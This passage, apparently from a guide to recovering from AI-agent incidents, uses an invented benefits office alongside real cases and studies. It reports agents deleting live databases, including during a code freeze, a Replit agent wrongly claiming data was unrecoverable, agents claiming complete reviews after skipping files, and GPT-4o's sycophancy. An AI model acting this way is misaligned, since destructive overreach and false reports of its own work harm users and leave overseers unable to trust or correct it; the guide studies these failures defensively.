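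Press accounts differ on how much of the data was recovered. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported the loss without any recovery, and The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported a partial restore with large gaps. Both drew on Crane's first post. Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) for ABC News. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full". The partial restore was therefore an early stage, and the later reports supersede the earlier ones.

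Crane wrote that Railway still had no answer after more than 30 hours, and later that Railway's chief executive got the data back within 30 minutes. Both accounts can be true, because Railway told ABC News that it counted the half-hour from when its team connected with Crane.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation. The company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, although the data still existed. Customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's dashboard, but not those made through the older route that the agent used. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

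Other customers could not have relied on this recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the same command. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the help PocketOS had received. Someone replied that the two cases were "very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume. The benefits office's wrong incomes are also damage inside a database, so a safeguard of this kind would not cover them.

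By the time the full data came back, PocketOS's customers had been using the three-month-old copy and adding rebuilt bookings to it. The recovered database would have lacked anything new they had entered since the deletion, so somebody would have had to merge the two. A company in this position should keep the interim copy, mark which entries are reconstructions, and avoid overwriting either version until it has compared them.

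Backups also need to be stored where the same command can't reach them. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted an Australian pension fund's systems, including the copies in other regions. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. No AI was involved, but agents have made such deletions easier to cause. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) reports a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

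### Knight Capital's rollback

Restoring an earlier version of the software can also make things worse. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a fault in conventional trading software, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody checked the work. Power Peg no longer worked properly, because an earlier change had moved the part that detected when an order was complete.

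When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling even though customers' orders were already complete. Knight's staff could see a huge position building up but not where it came from. The firm had no procedure for such an incident and stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause.

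The technicians suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, and orders with the flag were still arriving, so the old function started there as well. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It could not reverse the trades and took a loss on billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

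Knight's rollback failed because the earlier version was safe only with the earlier inputs. Knight would have lost less by disconnecting from the market before looking for the cause. Rolling back a prompt could cause the same problem at the benefits office. Suppose someone wrote prompt 15 because a new document reader presented pay figures in a different layout. If engineers restored prompt 14 without changing the reader, the component might misread more letters than before.

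### Running the repair without causing a second incident

A script that corrects 892 incomes can do as much damage as the component did, and more quickly. The office should begin with a dry run, in which the script lists every change it would make but saves nothing. Someone then checks that the list contains 892 changes, all to the income field. A fortnightly wage that the component recorded as monthly should rise to about 2.17 times the wrong figure (26 ÷ 12), and four-weekly pay to about 1.08 times. If the list contains 1,900 changes, or any income goes down, the office should find out why before letting the script save anything.

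The dry run won't show what other programs do when an income changes. The case system may automatically recalculate the entitlement, send the claimant a letter and demand repayment. Staff should find out which of these actions a correction triggers and pause any they don't want yet.

Next, the office runs the script on a small batch. If the script mishandles 5% of records, a random batch of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a batch of 60 has a 95% chance. Staff should also add a few awkward cases, such as a claimant with two jobs. They then wait until the batch has been through a payment calculation and a nightly copy to the housing department, because some problems appear only at those stages.

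The script's changes should also be easy to reverse. Before each change, the script saves the current value and the record's version number. It writes the new income only if the record is still the version that staff checked. If a caseworker has edited case 4417 in the meantime, the script skips it and adds it to a list for a person to review. The reversal needs the same check, or it could overwrite edits that people made after the repair. The office should test the reversal on the small batch before relying on it for all 892.

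The account that runs the script needs permission only to change incomes in the listed cases. The token that Cursor found at PocketOS was meant for managing web addresses, but it could also delete the company's data. Limiting permissions matters even more if an AI agent writes or runs the repair.

The repair needs its own entries in the audit trail, under an account that neither the component nor staff use. Besides the usual fields, the entry for case 4417 would name the person who read the letter, the script's version, the batch number and whoever approved the batch. It would also refer to entry 48,213, where the component wrote 600. If the script is itself faulty, the office can then find every record it changed without searching all 12,000 again. Each changed record moves from "confirmed wrong" to "corrected" in the ledger once the case system has returned the new value from storage.

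## Checking that the records are now right

The invented benefits office has changed 1,203 wrong incomes, 892 by script and 311 by hand. Some of the new values may be wrong too, because a person misread a letter or the script mishandled a record. Nobody has compared another 10,200 records with a letter, and about 102 of them probably still hold a wrong income.

### What each kind of evidence can show

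The office can collect five kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest. Each would miss some errors.

| Evidence | What it can show | An error that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Success message | The script or agent finished without noticing a problem | The script wrote the new incomes to a field that the payment run does not read |
| Row counts and checksums | The database holds exactly what the repair file holds | Someone typed 1,030 into the repair file instead of 1,300 |
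| Invariants | The parts of a record agree with one another | Staff recorded 1,200 every four weeks as 1,200 a fortnight, and the monthly income of 2,600 follows correctly from that |
| Reconciliation with the wages that employers report | The record roughly agrees with a source that the AI component did not produce | The record holds 1,200 instead of 1,300, and the office ignores differences under 10% |
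| Fresh derivation from the letter, by someone who cannot see the corrected value | The record agrees with the letter | The office's guide tells staff to double fortnightly pay, so two people independently turn 600 into 1,200 |

The quick checks are worth running first, because a failure proves that something is wrong. If the script reports 892 updates but only 890 records have changed, someone needs to find out what happened to the other two. Passing these checks is much weaker evidence that the records are right. The four-weekly error in the table would have passed the dry run, because 2,600 is 2.17 times 1,200, which is the rise that staff expected for fortnightly pay.

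A checksum, a short value computed from stored data, is most useful for checking data that should not have changed. *DocOps* (2026), which tests AI agents on complex document edits, describes agents that complete the requested edit but damage something else, such as a formula or a validation rule. The benefits office can look for this kind of damage by copying the database just before the repair and comparing the copy with the live database just afterwards. Apart from edits that staff made in between, the only differences should be the listed incomes and anything calculated from them.

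Fresh derivation ranks above reconciliation here because the component misread letters. Reconciliation, however, can reveal a letter that was wrong to begin with. If a claimant gave last year's wage by mistake, even careful readers will copy the wrong figure. The office should use both methods when a lot of money is at stake.

The second reader should get the letter and an empty form, without the corrected value, because a person who sees the letter and 1,300 side by side only has to decide whether 1,300 looks right. Ordinary software can then compare the two answers. If they differ, a third person decides.

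Reading all 1,203 letters a second time costs £4,812. If staff get 2% of records wrong, about 24 of the new values are wrong, so the office pays roughly £200 for each error it finds. That is half the cost of finding an error among the unchecked records. These claimants have also already had a wrong income on record once, and their records cannot become "verified" without a second reading.

### Why the repairing agent's word is weak evidence

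When an office uses an AI agent to read the letters, run the repair or check the result, the agent's closing report is often the first evidence anyone sees. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such reports with logs of what the agents had done. Their test, OverclaimBench, consists of five jobs that each require an agent to review a set of files, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Every set of files was small enough for each model to take in at once, and nobody sabotaged the tools or pressured the agents to lie.

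The researchers ran 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended with a misleading report, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Most of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest did not mention the unread files.

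Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, to see whether the skipped work mattered.

| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Saw at least one line of every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted to gaps missed the most defects, but anyone reading their reports would know there was more to check. Even agents that had opened every file missed almost a third of the defects. In about one in six of those runs, the agent covered less than half of the lines. When an agent had seen all the evidence for a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time.

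These rates probably don't carry over to reading benefit letters. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding on purpose, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used an AI model to judge whether each report was misleading. But the comparison is easy to copy. If an agent reports that it has checked 892 letters, the office can use the audit trail to count how many it opened. If it opened only 610, the other 282 still need to be checked.

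Better training may reduce the problem but has not removed it. OpenAI traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench were misleading. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't solve the problem either. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate, the agents covered more files. In the runs where they still missed some, they hid the gap in their reports 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

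An agent can also report success because it did not notice a wrong result. Kraishan (*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, 2026) gave six models multi-step tasks in simulated settings, such as a travel booking system, and made one tool call go wrong in most runs. The tool returned either an error, such as a timeout, or a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. The benefits office's 600 would fit in that range, since it is 54% below 1,300.

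Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked normally. If false alarms are equally common when a value is wrong, agents detected about 44% of the wrong values ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8)). Kraishan then told two of the models to check after every call that the result was what they expected. These models treated 59.6% of the wrong values as problems with the instruction and 60.6% without it.

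The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, all older or smaller than the best available now, so current agents may notice more. An office still should not rely on an instruction to "double-check". It is safer to have ordinary code read the value back from the database and compare it with the repair file.

Agents may fail to use evidence they already have. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the run before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They suggest giving this unused evidence to an independent judge. In the benefits office, the second checker should therefore receive the letter itself rather than the first agent's summary.

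### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

An agent can also be wrong when it reports that something is beyond repair. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted customer Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The agent told Lemkin that it could not roll the database back and had destroyed every earlier version. On 19 July, Lemkin posted that the agent was wrong and that the rollback had worked.

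The AI Incident Database and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* both quote Lemkin's statement, so they count as one source. The Stack adds some support by quoting Replit's own quick-start guide, which states that a rollback also reverses database changes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin had no way to roll back, but it also cited Replit's chief executive as saying that the company had backups. Lemkin's own account of the successful rollback is the better evidence.

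If a customer had believed the agent's report that the data was gone, they might have spent weeks rebuilding it by hand or overwritten the copy that could have been restored. Before accepting that data is gone, someone should read the host's documentation, ask its support staff, and try restoring the data to a separate copy.

### Damage that looks like a normal document

Damage can be harder to see when an agent edits whole documents instead of single fields. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation. They asked a model to make a change and then reverse it. For example, the model might split an organisation's ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger.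 Each test had ten round trips, or 20 edits.

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content by the end (19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29% for GPT-5.4). The average for all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. The other 16 models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and eleven older or smaller OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, o1, o3 and GPT OSS 120B).

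Models often completed several round trips almost without loss and then lost 10% or more of the document in a single trip. These large losses made up at least 80% of the total loss for every model, so a clean result on the first few edits is weak evidence that later ones will be clean. The weaker models mostly deleted content, which a row count might reveal, but the strongest mostly changed content while leaving it in place, so the row count would still be right.

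Laban and colleagues scored each document with a program written for its type. The recipe program compares ingredients, quantities and steps, so listing 800 grams of butter instead of 200 lowers the score sharply. The researchers then used 9,851 results to test whether general-purpose measures could do the same job. The best was GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. Among documents still close to their original length, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the specialised programs' scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents identically. The correlation for simple text comparison was about 0.4. AI judges also tended to give high marks to documents that looked similar but contained serious errors.

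The specialised programs may miss some damage themselves, so they are a good but imperfect standard for comparison. The benefits office example shows why the results were weak. If a 5,000-character case record gives an income of 600 instead of 1,300, it is still more than 99.9% identical to the correct record. The office should compare the income field exactly, along with every other field that affects a payment, and ignore any overall similarity score.

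After these results drew attention, Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It described the benchmark as a stress test with simple tools and little human checking, and noted that production systems can reduce such damage with verification steps. The 25% figure is therefore not an estimate of what a well-designed workflow would lose, especially one that writes a single field.

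Newer models tested on office files still often produce valid files with wrong content. In *WordEval* (2026), Claude Opus 5 failed 83 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. It produced no document in 24 of them. In the other 59, the document was valid but the edit was wrong, often because the right object had the wrong setting. A check that the file exists and opens would have missed those 59 failures. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed more visibly, delivering no document in 41.7% of cases.

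Average scores can also hide failures. In *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), the coding agent Codex averaged 94 out of 100 on 20 medium-difficulty edits, but only 11 of the 20 passed every strict check. On the hard tasks, the three systems tested delivered valid files, but none of their work passed. If the benefits office reported that its corrected records were "94% right on average", readers couldn't tell whether every record had a trivial flaw or 6% of them had a completely wrong income.

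### When two checks miss the same errors

Since every check misses something, the office will want more than one. How much a second check adds depends on how often it misses the errors that got past the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

About 1,305 of the 12,000 original records are wrong. Suppose the office applies two checks to every record, and each check on its own misses 10% of errors. The first check leaves about 130 wrong records. If the second is independent of the first, it misses 10% of those, and 13 remain. If it misses 60% of them because both checks tend to fail on the same letters, 78 remain, six times as many.

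Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, because the second check misses 10% of all errors in both cases. In the dependent case, it misses 60% of the errors that the first missed but only about 4% of those that the first caught. A supplier could truthfully advertise two checks that each catch 90% of errors, and a buyer who multiplied the miss rates would expect the pair to catch 99% when it actually catches 94%.

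The office can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by planting many known errors in copies of records (never in live ones) and running both checks on them. If the first check missed ten of 100 planted errors and the second missed six of those ten, the estimated overlap would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 88%. It is more efficient to plant errors of the kind that the first check tends to miss, such as letters that say "every other Friday". It is also sensible to confirm that each planted error can be found, because one that nobody could find would make any check look bad. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each planted defect, and that it no longer did so once they had removed the defect.

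Checks are more likely to fail together when they share something:

- the same AI model, or models that tend to make the same mistakes
- the same poor scan of a letter
- the same written instructions
- sight of the first checker's answer

The office guide's rule to double fortnightly pay shows the problem with shared instructions. Ten readers who followed it would all turn 600 a fortnight into 1,200 a month, so their agreement would not show that the figure was right. One of them should work from the legal definition of monthly income instead. Employers' wage reports also provide a separate check because they do not depend on the guide.

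### How many records could still be wrong

The residual error bound is the largest share of records that could still be wrong, at a stated level of confidence, given the checks made. Suppose the office compares the 10,500 unflagged records with employers' wage reports, reads the letters wherever the two disagree, and corrects any errors it finds. Staff then check a random sample of 300 of the 10,500 records and find no errors.

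Staff have to check a new sample, because they have already corrected the three errors they found in the first sample of 300. Checking the same 300 again would find nothing wrong even if nobody had corrected any errors in the other 10,200.

If a share *p* of the records is wrong, each random pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right, and the chance that all *n* picks are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

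(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3 ÷ *n*

For 300 records, this gives about 1%. The office can be 95% confident that no more than about 104 of the 10,500 records are wrong. (The bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The two-sided ranges for the earlier samples put 2.5% at each end, so their upper limits are slightly higher.)

| Records checked, all correct | Largest share still wrong | Out of 10,500 | Cost at £4 each |
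|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 511 | £240 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 104 | £1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 31 | £4,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | £12,000 |

A clean sample of 300 is weaker evidence than it may seem. The office estimated that 105 of these records were wrong before it used the wage reports. If the comparison with those reports had found none of them, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the office would normally need about 3,000 checks. About 2,500 would be enough here, because a sample that large covers almost a quarter of the records and leaves fewer unchecked records that could be wrong.

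If staff find one error in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or 165 records. Correcting that record lowers the possible total by only one. Drawing another 300 and reporting only that sample would be misleading, because an office that keeps drawing samples will eventually get one with no errors. If 1% of records are wrong, ten separate samples of 300 have about a 40% chance of including at least one with no errors. The office should decide the sample size in advance and count every record it checks.

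Missing letters cause a similar problem. If five of the 300 letters are missing and staff replace those records with five whose letters are easier to find, the bound no longer covers records without letters, which may be the most likely to be wrong. Staff should keep the original five records in the sample, look for another source to check them against, and count any they cannot settle as possible errors.

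The calculation also assumes that the readers notice every wrong record in the sample. If they notice 90% of them, the bound rises from 104 records to about 116. But the remaining errors got past a detector and the wage reports, so they may be unusually hard to spot. If the readers notice only 40% of them, the bound is about 261. The office can estimate the share that readers notice by mixing planted errors into the sample. These should be as hard to spot as the errors it is worried about.

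However low the bound, unchecked records stay "unknown" in the ledger, even if a manager signs them off.

### Checking most where an error would do most harm

The bound counts every wrong record equally, although a wrong income figure may inconvenience one claimant and put another at risk of eviction. Suppose that 500 of the 10,500 records belong to people whom a wrong payment would especially harm, such as those already behind with their rent. The office can afford to read 800 letters, at a cost of £3,200.

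| How the office uses 800 checks | Possible errors among the 500 | Possible errors in the rest, if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample from all 10,500 | Up to 38 | Up to 39 |
| All 500, plus a random 300 from the other 10,000 | None, apart from reading mistakes | Up to 99 |

The simple random sample gives a lower overall limit on remaining errors, 39 of the 10,500 records. But it would include only about 38 of the 500 people, and even if all 38 records were correct, 7.6% of that group's records could still be wrong. In the worst case, nearly all the remaining errors would affect the people they would hurt most. Reading all 500 letters rules that out, but more errors could remain elsewhere. Most offices should probably accept that tradeoff, unless an error would do nearly as much harm in the larger group.

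The office should not use the recorded income to decide who belongs in the high-harm group, because that figure may be wrong. Rent arrears, recent hardship claims and deductions for old debts are safer guides, provided that staff did not base those entries on the wrong income.

The office should also consider harm when checking the corrected records, because a mistaken correction can underpay people, whereas the component's error overpaid them. If staff recorded £1,200 every four weeks as fortnightly pay, the claimant's recorded monthly income would be £2,600 instead of £1,300. If the payment falls by 30p for each pound of income, the claimant would lose £390 a month. If the office cannot arrange a second reading of all 1,203 letters before the next payment run, it should start with the corrections that cut payments most.

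## Checking that the AI component no longer makes the error

While other staff check the corrected records, engineers at the invented benefits office have to show that the component will not write more wrong incomes. They can test it on 1,800 letters from the incident window, which staff have already read to find the right income for each. The component misread 1,203 of these letters and read the other 597 correctly. Before changing anything, the engineers pick 400 of the misread letters at random and set them aside for a final test.

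### Testing a repair

The engineers first reproduce the error. They run the other 803 misread letters through the component as it was during the incident, with prompt 15 and the same model version, settings and document reader. If it gets 700 of them wrong again, they have a test that the faulty version fails. Without such a test, it would mean little if the repaired version passed, because the faulty version might have passed too.

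Next, the engineers look for the cause. In this example, prompt 15 made three changes to prompt 14, including a new instruction to record pay "exactly as the letter states it". The engineers remove only that instruction and run the letters again. If the errors almost disappear, and return when they restore it, the instruction is very probably the cause. Reversing all three changes together might also stop the errors, but the engineers wouldn't know which change to avoid in future.

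Prompt 16 corrects only that instruction. The engineers then rerun the 803 letters with it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that helps with this kind of test by recording every model call and tool call in a failed run, then replaying the run with one part live and recorded results used for the rest. For case 4417, the office could give the model the saved text of letter 3098, so that the document reader could not cause any difference in the answer.

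Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, including a request to sell about $1,000 of shares that became a sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, their tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. Tests that replayed every step from the recording also failed the repaired code, because they never ran it. The researchers used a simulated model that always gave the same answers, so the results don't show how well the method works with a real one. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired code. No test built from the recordings could have detected 110 of these, because each recording contained only one input.

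The benefits office therefore needs variants of the incident letters too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether the answers to related inputs compare as they should. If an engineer changes "600 a fortnight" in a letter to "300 a week" or "1,200 every four weeks", the monthly income should still be 1,300, and if the engineer doubles the wage, it should double. These checks work even on letters that nobody has read and can cover phrases that are rare in real letters.

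The engineers also have to check that prompt 16 has not caused new errors. A prompt that stresses fortnightly pay might lead the component to convert monthly salaries as if they were fortnightly. A claimant who earns £1,300 a month would have a recorded income of about £2,817, and the office would underpay them by £455 a month. If prompt 16 fixed all 1,305 errors but broke 1% of the other 10,695 records, accuracy would still rise from 89% to 99%, even though 107 people would have a new error. The engineers should therefore run the 597 correctly read letters again and check each one where the component's reading changes.

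When prompt 16 is final, the engineers test the component on the 400 letters they set aside. If it reads them all correctly, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misreads no more than about 0.7% of similar letters. If it misreads any and they edit the prompt in response, they need new letters for the next final test, because they have now fitted the prompt to these.

### When the error will not come back

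When engineers rerun the letters from the incident and every answer is right, the AI component may still make the error. They may have run too few tests, or their test setup may differ from the live one.

In March 2026, Anthropic released a change to its coding agent, Claude Code, that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, and the agent gradually lost the record of why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most of the sessions that staff tested. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Because the bug appeared only after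 a session had been idle for over an hour, a test that always starts a new session would not have found it.

OpenAI's Codex team received complaints about its coding agent in 2025 but had no clear fault to reproduce. Tibo reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) that the company moved all its staff to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on or off. A small group then proposed possible causes and tested them one by one. They found several small faults rather than one large one. For example, accuracy fell when the agent had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly to make room for more.

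If the benefits office still cannot reproduce the error, it should record the cause as unknown and not call the component fixed. It can still undo the suspect change, provided that the older version works with the rest of the workflow. In 2025, Anthropic did this for its Claude Sonnet 4 model, although its engineers could not reproduce the suspected bug in that model (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

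The office can also use ordinary code instead of the model to do the conversion. The model could still copy the wrong pay frequency, so staff should keep handling letters about pay that isn't monthly for longer.

### How many runs are enough

Because a model's answers vary, one correct answer is weak evidence that the error is fixed. *AgentAssay* (2026) changes the usual test criterion from whether a system passed to whether it passes "with sufficient probability". If a fault appears in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. The chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 29 runs.

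| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that one test misses it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the repaired version runs 29 times without the error, engineers can be 95% confident that the fault appears in no more than about 10% of runs, but they can't conclude that it has gone. They also have to count every run. If they run a test up to three times and stop at the first pass, they will miss a fault that appears in half of all runs 87.5% of the time.

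The runs must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same letter usually aren't. Suppose the engineers run 40 letters about fortnightly pay 25 times each, and all 1,000 runs succeed. Prompt 16 might still misread every letter that says "every other Friday". If 5% of letters about fortnightly pay use that phrase, a random sample of 40 has about a 13% chance of including none of them, in which case rerunning the sample won't reveal the error. A random sample of 1,000 different letters would almost certainly include some with the phrase.

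If the 1,000 runs were independent tests, they would suggest that the component misreads at most 0.3% of such letters. Counting only the 40 letters gives a limit of about 7%. The right limit depends on how similar the results for one letter are. Let *r* be the correlation between two runs of the same letter, which is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the other and 1 if they always agree. The 1,000 runs are then equivalent to about 1,000 ÷ (1 + 24*r*) independent ones.

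| Correlation between runs of one letter | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 294 |
| 0.5 | 77 |
| 1 | 40 |

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) avoids this mistake. Several agents attempted the same tasks, so the paper's test of their combined results counts each task once, however many agents attempted it. The benefits office has hundreds of letters with known answers, so it should generally run many of them a few times each, then rerun any that fail even once.

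Repeated runs matter more when people depend on the component being right every time. Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k is *p*ᵏ. If the component reads each letter correctly 99% of the time, a claimant who sends 12 letters a year has an 89% chance of having them all read correctly. At 90% per letter, the chance is 28%.

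Suppliers may instead quote pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. A component that is right half the time scores 97% on pass@5 but 3% on pass^5, the chance that all five runs succeed. A buyer needs the pass^5 figure if nobody will pick out the right answer.

The engineers can estimate pass^5 for one letter from 25 runs. If one run failed, a random five of the 25 will include the failure a fifth of the time, so the estimate is 80%. They should calculate this for each letter and then average, since an overall success rate doesn't show whether the same people are affected each time. A component that is right 99% of the time might make occasional random mistakes for everyone, or misread every letter from 1% of claimants. The second fault is easier to find and fix, but until then it affects the same people every month.

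### Errors that survive a restart

Engineers usually test a freshly started component, but the live one may restart with saved plans, notes and summaries. Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems provides the most direct evidence that wrong information in such records persists.

The runs came from two public collections and covered six systems. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole log and filled in 38 fields, including where the error began, whether anything contradicted it and what the agents did next. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The flag came from the erring agent or the agent coordinating the work in 17 of these runs, a tool or checker in nine, and another agent in three. In 14 more runs, an agent expressed doubt but no action followed. No response fully removed the wrong information, although four removed part of it. The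 agents typically made a new plan that kept the wrong information, then got stuck again in a slightly different way. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs.

Nobody has compared Claude's records with a human annotator's. Earlier human labels existed for 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the label. However, the labels marked the decisive mistake, which can come after the error starts. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in sandboxes (closed test environments), so the percentages may not apply to an office. Even so, no response fully removed the wrong information, which is a strong reason to look for it before a restart.

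The benefits office should run its tests twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the memory that the component will use in service. If only the second run fails, the error is in the memory. Engineers should also search for:

- notes and case summaries that the component wrote during the incident window
- plans for unfinished tasks
- cached answers (saved ones that the software reuses instead of asking the model again)
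- past outputs that the prompt uses as examples

It is usually safest to delete these and rebuild them from the letters and corrected records. But some of what an agent learned during a failure may be useful. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns an agent to an earlier point and lets it keep general knowledge and an account of why the last attempt failed, but not claims about the current state of its surroundings. On simulated science tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, agents succeeded 76.8% of the time with this method, 70.5% when they kept the lessons without going back, and 69.4% when they went back without the lessons. In the benefits office, the component could keep a note that "every other Friday" means fortnightly pay, once a person has checked it, but should lose the note that a certain claimant earns 600 a month.

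### Turning an incident into a rule

AIR, Xiao and colleagues' incident routine for agents, ends by writing a rule against plans like the one that caused the incident. For example, if an agent copied a sensitive system file into an open folder, the rule would cover any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. AIR then checks each new plan against the rule and blocks matches before any tool runs.

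Xiao and colleagues tested the rules by running the same risky tasks in three rounds, adding or refining rules after each incident.

| Agent and number of tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code (100) | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Acts in a simulated home (100) | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser (50) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped 54 incidents, so each must cover more than one exact case. But the tasks were the same in every round, so the fall in incidents shows that the rules prevent repeats and is much weaker evidence about new kinds of incident. AIR can also learn only from incidents it detects. In the main tests, people wrote the detection rules from the list of risks in each test set. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, some were too narrow, such as a rule about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other dangerous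 objects.

The benefits office's error would be hard for a rule of this kind to catch, because the plan "Write the income from letter 3098 to case 4417" is the same whether the income is 600 or 1,300. A rule against recording fortnightly pay as monthly would depend on the model identifying the pay as fortnightly, which it failed to do before. A check in ordinary code, or one that uses employers' wage reports, does not depend on the model to do this.

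Blocking a bad result leaves its cause in place. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, a growing habit among its models of mentioning goblins in metaphors. Answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI traced the habit to a training signal for that personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. It removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI gave that model an instruction to suppress such mentions in Codex. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. A benefits office that relies on a similar instruction should test whether the error returns if someone deletes it.

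### What OpenAI and Anthropic accepted as proof

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately, and later suspected that they did harm only in combination.

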